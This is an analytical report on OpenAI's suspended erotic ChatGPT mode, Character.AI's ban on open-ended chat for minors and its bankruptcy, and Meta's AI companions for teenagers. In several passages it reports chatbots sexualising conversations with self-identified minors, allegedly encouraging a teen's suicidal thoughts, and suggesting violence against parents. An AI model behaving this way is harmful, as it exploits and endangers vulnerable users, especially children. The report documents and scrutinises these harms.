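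In mid-March the Journal reported that OpenAI hoped to launch the mode in about a month. Within two weeks the Financial Times reported that the company had put the mode, known internally as "Citron mode", on hold indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this to the newspaper.

### Emotional attachment

The council's unanimous vote is strong evidence of what informed people expected, but it doesn't measure the mode's effects. OpenAI employees with similar worries told the Journal that the mode might lead to compulsive use, push users towards increasingly extreme content, and displace real social and romantic relationships. One senior employee left partly because of the plan and told the Financial Times that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family".

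The closest available figure is OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million users a week already showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. They had become attached to a chatbot that wasn't supposed to write erotica, so it's reasonable to fear that an erotic mode would increase their number. But the estimate can't show how many more users would become attached, or how many of those already attached were worse off for it.

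Kirk and colleagues' experiment with relationship-seeking chatbots also provides some evidence, but it did not test sexual conversation, which might be more habit-forming than warmth or bore people sooner.

Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* that an OpenAI spokeswoman compared the planned chats to "smut rather than pornography". She also said that ChatGPT would encourage users to seek real-world relationships. Her comparison was about how explicit the text would be, but the council was more worried about who seemed to be writing it. A tame love letter from a companion that remembers the user's bad week could create a stronger attachment than a graphic scene between two strangers.

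Adler thought OpenAI should have to prove that it had reduced the risks before bringing erotica back. He acknowledged that it had published statistics on distress that October, but pointed out that it gave no earlier figures for comparison. OpenAI did report that ChatGPT's replies to people in distress had improved, but that doesn't show that fewer people were in distress. Adler suggested regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, so that outsiders could follow the trend.

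OpenAI eventually gave a lack of "empirical evidence" as a reason for holding back the erotic mode in 2026. A year earlier, doubts about evidence had helped delay a mild restriction. After the 2025 study with MIT linked heavy use to loneliness, safety researchers suggested nudging people to take breaks during marathon sessions. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at the company considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months. Waiting for evidence that a feature is safe is more cautious than waiting for stronger evidence of harm before restricting it, and it makes particular sense before a launch, when there are no attached users to upset.

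### How many minors would get through

OpenAI's age-prediction system estimates from a person's behaviour in ChatGPT whether they are under 18. The Journal reported that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If the erotic mode had relied on this system alone, the number of minors with access would have been:

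100 million × 0.12 = 12 million

Far fewer minors would have used the erotic mode than would have had access to it. If one in ten of those with access had tried it, that would be 1.2 million children and teenagers a week. Even an error rate of 1%, far lower than the reported one, would have given a million minors access.

The Financial Times put the error rate at more than 10%. OpenAI replied that this was normal for the industry and that it was still improving the system, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. Some coverage took the figure to mean that the system misjudged one in ten of all users. That would be a different problem, since most of those users could be adults mistaken for teenagers. The Journal's 12% covers only minors, so it is more useful here.

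The same error looks much smaller as a share of all accounts with access. OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, of whom roughly 800 million would have been adults. If the system had recognised every adult correctly, 812 million accounts would have had access, and 12 million of them, or about 1.5%, would have belonged to minors. OpenAI could truthfully have said that more than 98% of the people with access were adults, but parents would probably have cared more about the 12 million minors.

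OpenAI may not have meant to rely on age prediction alone. Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults, and Business Today (2026) expected that users would have to confirm their age. OpenAI already had a way to check, since adults wrongly placed in the under-18 version could regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. Requiring a selfie from everyone who wanted erotica would have kept out most of the 12 million, though some teenagers would have had an older sibling take the selfie. But few people want to send a company their photograph in order to read erotica, so the requirement would also have put off many of the adults who made the feature attractive to OpenAI.

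### Training a model to write only what is allowed

ChatGPT's models had learned to avoid sexual content in general. For the erotic mode, they had to learn to write a sex scene between two willing adults but refuse the same scene if one character was a child, unwilling or a close relative of the other.

People familiar with the work told the Financial Times that developing the erotic mode was harder than expected. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models trained on data with sexual content also produced illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, and that engineers had trouble filtering them out. The Wall Street Journal described similar difficulty in blocking child sexual abuse material and non-consensual scenes.

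Role-play makes the distinction even harder because a story develops over many messages. A character's age may come up only after 20 messages, when the model has already been playing a romance, and a user who knows where the limit is can approach it in small steps. In the role-playing game of 2021, the model had also crossed that limit without a user leading it there.

Even good safeguards may not be enough. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that adults have a million erotic conversations a day, that 1% of them drift into prohibited content and that the safeguards stop 99% of those. That still leaves 100 prohibited conversations a day, any one of which would be enough for a news story or a prosecution.

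OpenAI planned to limit the risk by allowing erotic text at launch but not erotic images, voice or video. This would have prevented the kind of scandal that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced when people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including children. It would have done much less to stop users from becoming attached to the chatbot, since people fell in love with their Replika companions largely through text.

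This objection is the weakest reason for an indefinite hold. Engineers may solve a training problem, and a company confident that they will would normally just set a later date.

### What investors doubted

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". According to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, investor criticism and internal resistance were reportedly decisive.

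A rough calculation supports the investors on the size of the gain. Fortune (2025) cited research that counted about 29 million active users of chatbots made for romantic or sexual bonding, not including Character.AI or people who used ordinary chatbots that way. Suppose a tenth of them had taken out a new $20 subscription to ChatGPT. That would have brought in:

2.9 million × $20 × 12 = $696 million a year

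This is a lot of money for most companies, but it would have added only about 3.5% to OpenAI's annualised revenue, which passed $20 billion in 2025 according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. The estimate could be too low, because the mode might also have stopped existing subscribers from cancelling. It could also be too high, because a tenth is a generous guess and many of the 29 million may already have been paying for ChatGPT.

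The possible losses were harder to calculate but could have been much larger. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, and in March it listed them among the top risks to its business in a document for investors. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was investigating how chatbots from OpenAI and other companies affected children. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock-market listing as early as the end of 2026.

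In October 2025, the investor Mark Cuban argued that the erotic mode would hurt OpenAI's business (Fortune, 2025). If there was any chance that children could reach explicit content, he said, parents and school districts would block ChatGPT without waiting to see whether the age checks worked, and OpenAI would lose ordinary users who had never wanted erotica. Cuban said he had no objection to adults reading it, but he worried about children forming emotional relationships with AI without their parents' knowledge.

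### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, was among the critics of the erotic mode. The company fired her in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, according to the Journal's report, which The Currency republished in part. OpenAI told her she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," she said.

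OpenAI said she had made "valuable contributions" and denied that her dismissal was related to concerns she had raised, as TechSpot also reports. Many headlines called her the executive who had opposed adult mode, which could lead readers to assume that OpenAI fired her for it. The sequence of events fits that explanation and OpenAI's account equally well. An employee can be right about a product and still mistreat a colleague, and a company can use a complaint as a pretext. Outsiders have no good way to decide between the two accounts.

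Her departure meant that OpenAI lost a senior critic of the plan before making its final decision. The company still suspended the mode less than three months after she left, so the opposition did not depend on her.

### Concern for users or a change of strategy

OpenAI said it put the mode on hold to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, and to concentrate on core products such as coding assistants instead of "side quests". The second reason has good support, because OpenAI closed Sora, its AI video generator and social app, in the same week. Sora used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue. After the closure, a licensing deal with Disney, which had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, collapsed. OpenAI said it would move resources to robotics and software agents. Investors were reportedly more interested in a "super app" that would combine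 ChatGPT with coding tools.

Strategy also explains the timing better than the objections do. OpenAI had known about the council's objections since January, and the staff dispute was older, yet in mid-March it still hoped to launch within about a month. By 26 March, its attitude to secondary projects in general had changed. CSET's *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) summarises an Axios article that also treats the decision as part of a shift towards business tools.

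Saving money is a less convincing reason for cancelling the erotic mode than for closing Sora. Generating video takes far more computing power than generating text, so closing Sora freed capacity that cancelling text-based erotica mostly would not. The erotic mode did take up the time of engineers and policy staff, and long conversations under a flat monthly fee would have cost some money.

OpenAI also didn't retreat from every new consumer product. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which needed age prediction, special behaviour rules and a good deal of policy work. If lack of time had been the only obstacle to the erotic mode, the company could have returned to it after the spring reorganisation.

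Concern for users most likely mattered mainly through its effect on the company's risks. Warnings from advisers and staff did not stop the project on their own, but they made it much easier to imagine the next lawsuit, in which a plaintiff could quote a member of OpenAI's own council predicting the harm. Investors then weighed that risk against a modest gain. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, similarly describes worries about society and the company's reputation together.

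OpenAI gave up relatively little by cancelling the erotic mode before launch. The mode had no users who might protest, as users had over GPT-4o, and no daily usage to lose. OpenAI offered no substitute to adults who had been looking forward to it, apart from the friendlier personality settings it had introduced for everyone.

### xAI and Microsoft

xAI, by contrast, had already added sexually explicit companion characters to its chatbot by the time of Altman's announcement (Fortune, 2025). A smaller company trying to catch up with ChatGPT has more reason to accept such a risk, because a few million devoted users would matter more to it and it has fewer cautious customers to lose.

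xAI's troubles since then are often cited as a warning against erotic chatbots. The images that people made with Grok drew condemnation around the world, and in March 2026 three teenagers, two of them still minors, sued the company in California over child sexual abuse material. They accused xAI of fostering an environment in which it could spread. The scandal was about images of real people, though, and not about its companion characters. It shows how badly sexual content can go wrong when a company controls it poorly, but it provides little evidence on whether companions harm the adults who use them. The scandal still affected OpenAI, since investors there reportedly became more worried about the erotic mode because of it.

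In October 2025, about a week after Altman's post, CNBC reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had said the company would not provide erotica and that others would build it. This was an easy promise for Microsoft to make because it sells mainly to businesses, schools and governments, which have no use for an erotic assistant and might object to buying from a company that offered one. Microsoft was also a major backer of OpenAI, so it stood to share in any profit from ChatGPT's erotic mode without offering one itself.

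### Since the suspension

OpenAI had not revived the mode by September 2026. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that the project had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic content. The age problem also remained. An erotic mode for adults would depend on the teen version reliably refusing the same requests, but in October Common Sense Media found that safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as promised, as Harrison Dupré reported.

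OpenAI promised research that could settle some of these questions, but it gave little detail, and when AFP asked for more in March, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add". A convincing study would need to give randomly chosen adults access to erotic chat and ask them over several months about their relationships and whether they felt able to stop. To run such a trial on ChatGPT, OpenAI would first need a working erotic mode that kept out minors and illegal content. Studying people who already use erotic companions elsewhere would be quicker and safer. But those people chose to use the apps, so it would be hard to separate cause from effect, as it was in the research on heavy ChatGPT users.

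## Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, its main feature, by 25 November. Unlike OpenAI's erotic mode, which was dropped before any customer had used it, this was a feature people already relied on. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company would eventually have done this anyway. By then, though, it faced several lawsuits from families, a federal inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors.

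### What the company took away

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021. Open-ended chat with characters was the core of the product. Colin Adams, who later became chief executive, told a bankruptcy court that active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the app (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*).

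In the United States, the app accepted users aged 13 and over. Rachel Metz of Bloomberg reported that minors already had a more limited version, which used a different model and restricted the characters they could talk to and the kinds of conversation. The new policy ended open-ended chat for minors entirely, whatever the subject.

The company first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. Adams later reported average use of roughly two hours a day. If minors used the app about as much as everyone else, the first limit would mainly have affected the heaviest users.

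In place of chat, the company offered minors ways to make videos, stories and streams with characters. They could also still read their old conversations, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Anand told Metz that users came to the app for a creative outlet and wanted "to be able to role play", which they could do in other formats. A teenager could still put an invented character in a video, but could no longer tell that character about a bad day at school and get a reply, which was probably the whole attraction for some users.

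To identify minors, Character.AI built its own age-estimation model and began using Persona, an identity-verification company that OpenAI also uses. EMARKETER reported that Character.AI would at first estimate age from the type of character a person chose to talk to. This method would have trouble correctly classifying an adult who likes cartoon characters or a 15-year-old who prefers detectives.

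### How many users it affected

Anand told the New York Times that Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users and that fewer than 10% of them gave an age under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. By those figures, the ban affected fewer than about 2 million users.

State attorneys general later gave a similar figure in a court filing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, the company's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, of which about 2.1 million, or 9.7%, had a declared age under 18.

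Both figures depend on the ages people entered when they signed up. The attorneys general argued that the company had probably recorded many minors as adults, because it lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025. If one in ten of the 19.5 million supposed adults were really a minor, the number of minors would rise from 2.1 million to about 4 million, or 19% of accounts, and a ban based on declared ages would reach only about half of them.

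A tenth of accounts may also produce more or less than a tenth of use. If teenagers talked for longer than adults, the company gave up a larger share of its engagement than of its users.

### A year of pressure

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died that February, minutes after messaging one of the company's chatbots. The suit alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. On the day Garcia sued, the company introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* adds that the changes included more moderation and better detection of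 talk about self-harm.

Two Texas families sued that December over children aged 11 and 17. One of their allegations was that a chatbot had suggested killing one's parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's case to go ahead. The company had argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output, and Conway was not prepared to accept that at such an early stage. Her ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had harmed Setzer, but it meant the company could no longer expect a quick dismissal and might have to hand over internal documents.

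That August, 44 attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies alleging that their chatbots had sexualised conversations with minors and encouraged violence and drug use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). In September, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how the chatbots of seven companies, including Character.AI, affect children. The families of three more minors sued that month, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

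Reporters also found embarrassing characters. In October the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found one modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It had been used in more than 3,000 conversations, and it kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. Character.AI later removed it.

On 13 October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. It requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is not a person when users might mistake it for one, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, about five weeks after Character.AI's own deadline.

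On 28 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill that would stop AI companies from offering companion chatbots to minors. Character.AI announced its ban the next day.

### Why the company acted when it did

In announcing the ban, Character.AI cited outside pressure as a reason. The company said it had considered feedback from parents and safety experts. It also wrote that news reports and regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers, "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE (2025)). That qualification matters because the company had spent the previous year improving its filters, which do little to prevent emotional dependence.

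Anand put more weight on strategy and on the unknown effects of long chats. He told Metz that he saw AI entertainment as much more than chat, and said of long open-ended conversations, "We don't know whether they're good or bad." In another interview, he cited unanswered questions about long-term effects and OpenAI's admission that lengthy conversations can become unpredictable, and denied that the company was responding to specific safety concerns.

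Research may well have influenced him, since the OpenAI and MIT studies had come out seven months earlier. But Futurism noted that the announcement cited no internal safety research. Character.AI had records of conversations with a great many teenagers, so it was better placed than almost anyone to compare those who chatted for 20 minutes a day with those who chatted for three hours. If the company had relied mainly on such evidence, it would have had good reason to publish some of it.

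Futurism also pointed out that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits. A company being sued has a reason to leave them out and to describe its product's effects as unknown, since plaintiffs could quote an admission of harm. Banning the chats carried less legal risk than explaining why, because under federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent or that its earlier product was defective.

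The timing suggests that outside pressure, rather than a long-planned change of direction, led to the ban. When Character.AI announced it, the company was still building the replacement for minors and had given itself less than four weeks to finish. A company moving teenagers to a better format by choice would normally have completed that format first. Character.AI had also tightened its rules for minors once before, on the day a family sued. Anand's claim could still be true, because he said only that the company would "eventually" have acted, which could have meant several years later.

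It is harder to say which pressure mattered most. The law firm Morrison Foerster thought the timing, soon after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, suggested a "pragmatic" motive. That timing fits the suits filed in September 2025 better than Garcia's, which was already a year old. If the lawsuits had been enough on their own, the company might have acted after the ruling in May.

The legislation alone doesn't explain the decision either. SB 243 did not require a ban, though removing minors from chat would make compliance easier. The Senate bill would have required one, but Anand gave his interview to Metz on the day the senators announced it, so the company must already have decided. It may have known that such a bill was coming. Questions from regulators are the best-supported trigger, because they increased sharply in the two months before the ban and the company itself cited them. The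 lawsuits probably made waiting look more expensive.

### Critics and the company's reply

Some of the company's opponents in court welcomed the ban. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, said he hadn't seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Garcia was less impressed, calling the company's plan for checking ages "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work.

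Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project also represents plaintiffs, called the ban a good first step but said the original release should have had an age limit. She described the industry's usual approach as "move fast, launch a product globally, break minds", followed by small changes after young people had been harmed. Character.AI had accepted 13-year-olds for about three years before the ban, and its founders knew that Google had held back similar technology partly over safety. Those facts support her criticism of the timing, although the full ban was much more than a small change.

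Jain also objected that the ban did not change the product's design. Adults still had the features that had made teenagers dependent on a character, and she said some adults were vulnerable to the same manipulation. She asked what would happen to young people who suddenly lost a character they depended on. The gradual reduction in hours may have softened the loss a little, but the company allowed less than a month for it. Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that some teenagers were upset when the ban began to take effect.

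Character.AI replied to such criticism in general terms, saying it was going further than its competitors and wanted to set a "precedent that prioritizes teen safety". The comparison was fair, since Meta, for example, was planning to let parents block its AI characters. The company's position on adults was weaker, because if nobody knows whether long open-ended chats are good or bad, that is a reason for caution with 19-year-olds too.

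A better argument for treating adults differently is that they can more easily judge why a chatbot says what it does and have a stronger claim to decide for themselves. Bloomberg Government quotes a warning from the American Psychological Association that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a bot tells them. The warning supports an age limit but doesn't mean the design is safe for everyone above it.

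### Whether minors stayed out

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the ban. Australia's eSafety Commissioner tells parents that under-18s have been unable to use open-ended chat since 25 November 2025, but that describes the company's policy and doesn't show how well the ban works.

The most specific evidence comes from a lawsuit filed on 8 January. In Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Russell Coleman alleged that children could still easily reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate, among other workarounds. He also objected to Stories, one of the substitutes, in which minors choose the characters and set up a scenario between them. According to the complaint, some scenarios depicted explicit romantic relationships and violence. These are allegations by a party to the case, and the complaint's introduction does not include a figure for how often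 false birthdates worked.

In October 2026 a larger group of attorneys general also wrote that users could get around the ban, which applied only to people the company had correctly identified as minors. Their filing takes some of its facts from Kentucky's complaint, so it may not be independent confirmation.

The company's account suggests the ban took longer than promised. Rijo reports that, according to Adams's declaration, Character.AI spent "several months" from October 2025 restricting minors' access before eliminating it. Its public deadline was less than a month after the announcement. Some minors the company had identified may therefore have kept some access into the winter.

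The company checked some users' ages. In spring 2026, 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* listed "invasive age verification" among the changes annoying users. But an age check can annoy adults without stopping teenagers. To test it properly, people would have to open accounts with false birthdates, chat as teenagers do and record how long the system took to flag them. Even that would miss minors who moved to another companion app with looser rules.

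### Settlements and state action

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with five families, including Garcia's, on undisclosed terms. The settlements spared the families a trial, but no jury would decide whether the product had caused the deaths and injuries. The public also probably saw less of the company's internal evidence than a trial would have revealed.

Families kept suing after the ban. In December 2025, a month after the deadline, a family sued in Virginia over sexual conversations that a chatbot allegedly had with an 11-year-old (Mealey's, *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child* (2025)).

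Kentucky was the first US state to sue over an AI chatbot. Coleman asked for penalties, an order to change the company's practices and the surrender of profits. In May, the Pennsylvania Department of State, acting for the state's medical board, filed a narrower complaint about characters that posed as health professionals. Bot Mutiny reports that several other states had been negotiating with the company over child safety and privacy but had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy.

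### The bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it looks for a buyer, in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The next day Adams filed a sworn declaration on the company's finances. 404 Media obtained the declaration. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises the figures, and Rijo gives the monthly revenue.

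| Period | Average monthly spending on compute | Reported monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million from subscriptions in January |
| 2025 | $10 million | $0.5 million from advertising in July, its first full month |
| January to August 2026 | $7 million | $5.3 million from all sources in August, the highest total |

In 2026, the company spent more in an average month on compute, the processing power needed to run and train the models, than it took in during its best month. Salaries and benefits added about $2.5 million a month. By August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement. It had saved money by using cheaper chips, cutting staff and adapting freely available models instead of building its own.

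In a separate court application, the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The ban isn't on that list, although "regulatory engagement" could include it. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said its enormous legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

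The reported figures do not isolate the loss from the ban, but a rough estimate suggests that the direct loss was small. If minors had added 10% to August 2026 revenue, they would have brought in about $0.5 million more a month, compared with an overall loss of at least $8 million. The company would also have had to pay for their conversations. Revenue grew after the ban, but this does not show that the ban cost nothing, because the company was also adding advertisements and in-app purchases and spending more on marketing.

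The fall in users is harder to interpret. Anand gave a figure of about 20 million monthly users in October 2025, and Adams gave about 12 million a year later. The ban removed chat from fewer than 2 million declared minors, so they would account for at most a quarter of the difference even if all of them had left. Undeclared minors caught by the new age checks could raise that share. The company had also replaced models that users liked, and one user told 404 Media that the new one felt "lobotomized". Rijo notes that it is unclear from the declaration whether the company measured the 12 million users, or the average of 120 minutes a day, before or after the ban.

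Cost could in principle also have been a reason for the ban. In 2025 the company spent about 50 cents a month on computing for each of its 20 million users, and its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, or about 27 cents per user. If minors were typical users, removing them would have saved a net of at least 23 cents each, or nearly $0.5 million a month for 2 million people. The saving could have been much smaller, because some computing costs don't depend on the number of users, and minors could still make videos, which take more computing than text. Nobody is reported to have given cost as a reason, and at the time the ban seemed more likely to hurt the company. *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* (2025) warned that it could affect the startup's "bottom line".

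### The auction and the future of the ban

The company held an auction at the start of December 2026 and chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to buy its app, brand and models. The price was more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had demanded a year earlier that the company remove Disney characters, agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The two bids total about 2% of the company's $2.5 billion valuation in a 2024 deal with Google.

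Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that the winning bidder is a new company, formed in November and owned by a fund managed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. A Delaware court will consider both deals on 7 and 8 December. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI asked to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. People who sue over past harm may therefore have to seek payment from whatever the bankrupt company has left.

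The ban was voluntary, and the attorneys general warned in October that a buyer could reverse it. They asked that any new owner restrict minors' open-ended chats and check ages with something better than a declared birthdate. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's 48-page standard sale contract left out all nine of their conditions, though the court can still add such terms when it approves a sale. Later that month, 42 attorneys general asked the court to stop the company from selling users' chat histories, including minors' conversations about suicide and self-harm (IBTimes UK, *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*, 2026).

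Character.AI replied that it was selling a working app to a company that would run it, not data to a data buyer, and that the new owner was committed to its safety standards. It also said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The minors it has identified will therefore lose their accounts and saved conversations, in addition to the open-ended chat they lost under the ban. The accounts of minors who gave a false birthdate and were never caught will transfer to the new owner as adult accounts, with their chat histories.

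## Meta's AI characters and teenage users

On 23 January 2026, three months after Character.AI announced its ban, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, said it was doing this because it was building a better version. But internal messages from a lawsuit in New Mexico suggest that employees had pushed for stronger protections almost two years earlier and that the company's leaders had refused.

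### What the characters are

Meta AI, the company's general assistant, answers questions inside Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp and in its own app. The AI characters are companion features, and users can create their own. According to NDTV, people could exchange texts and "selfies" with Meta's bots or talk to them aloud, and Meta signed multi-million-dollar deals for the voices of actors such as John Cena and Judi Dench. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, believes such companions will be the future of social media.

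Teenagers aged 13 and over could use both the assistant and the companions, according to Common Sense Media. A survey by the same group, cited in October by Fortune (2025), found that more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions and that half used them regularly. The survey covered every company's companions, so it doesn't measure how many teenagers talked to Meta's.

### What staff asked for in 2024

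New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its apps. His office obtained emails and messages about the AI characters through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Some of them became public on 26 January 2026, three days after Meta announced the suspension.

Reuters quotes the state's main allegation, that "Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff", the employees who work on safety and abuse. They had warned that the companions could have sexual interactions, and according to Reuters, Zuckerberg approved access for minors anyway.

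The documents include a summary of Zuckerberg's views from February 2024. Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* reports that he wanted fewer restrictions than the safety teams had proposed and favoured "choice and non-censorship". He still wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers, though a rule limited to that group might not cover 16- and 17-year-olds.

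In March 2024, one Meta employee wrote to another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" (Meta's generative AI features), but that the managers in charge of those features "pushed back stating Mark decision". The exchange also covered work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be able to use.

Nick Clegg, who was Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also objected, warning that sexualised conversation could become a dominant use of the companions among teenagers and provoke a backlash. Clegg evidently expected this use to be popular, so a strict limit would have reduced engagement somewhat.

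Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the state had chosen its documents selectively. He said even those documents showed Zuckerberg ordering staff to keep "explicit AIs" away from younger users and to stop adults from making romantic characters who were under 18. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Romance AI Companions Can Talk to Minors About Sex* reports that Meta also called the state's portrayal "flawed and inaccurate" and said it had not intended to allow explicit interactions with minors.

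In both accounts, Zuckerberg opposed explicit chat with younger teenagers, so the accounts conflict less than they seem to. The remaining dispute is about non-explicit romantic chat and whether parents should have had an off switch. Stone's two examples don't address either point.

The evidence about Zuckerberg himself is second-hand. He wrote none of the released messages, and managers sometimes use a chief executive's name to win an argument. But the February summary and the March messages describe the same preference for fewer limits, which makes a misunderstanding less likely. The documents that Meta says are missing could still change this conclusion, for instance by showing that Zuckerberg had only postponed parental controls until engineers could build them properly.

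### The Wall Street Journal's tests

The dispute became public in April 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that employees in several departments worried that Meta had quietly made its companions capable of sexual fantasy in its rush to make them popular. Under pressure from Zuckerberg, Meta had loosened the bots' limits several times to make them "as engaging as possible". One change exempted romantic role-play from the company's ban on explicit content.

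The Journal's reporters also tested the bots, and one with John Cena's voice took part in a graphic sexual scenario with a tester who had identified herself as a 14-year-old girl. Fortune (2025) noted that the actors' contracts restricted such use of their voices.

Meta dismissed the tests as fringe cases. In a short comment on the Journal article, also titled *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users*, Hasnain doubted that anyone who had met ordinary chatbot users could believe this. Meta had a reasonable point about frequency, since a reporter trying to provoke a bot can't show how often teenagers have such conversations. But the test did show that telling the bot the user was 14 didn't stop it. If the February 2024 summary is accurate, the product broke even the looser rule Zuckerberg had wanted.

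By 28 April, two days after the Journal published its investigation, Fortune reported that Meta had changed how the bots behaved.

### The content standards

That August, Jeff Horwitz, who had written the Journal's investigation, reported for Reuters on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document runs to more than 200 pages and defines which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

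Meta's guidelines allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that the chatbots were not allowed to describe sexual actions to a child during role-play. Jackson (2025), in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, reports that the guidelines also accepted a reply that called a child's body "a work of art".

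Meta's staff noted in the document that an acceptable reply was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The standards therefore set a minimum, much like a social network's rules on what users may post. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, distinguished between a platform letting a user post offensive content and a company producing it through its own chatbot.

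Permissive content standards can also affect what a chatbot learns. Suppose a contractor has to compare two replies to a lonely 13-year-old, one friendly and one flirtatious. If the rules forbid flirting with children, the flirtatious reply fails, however much the user would enjoy it. Under Meta's standards both could pass, and if the contractor then chose the reply that seemed more engaging, the flirtatious one could win. The Journal's account suggests that Meta cared a good deal about making its chatbots engaging, but it doesn't establish that contractors chose replies this way.

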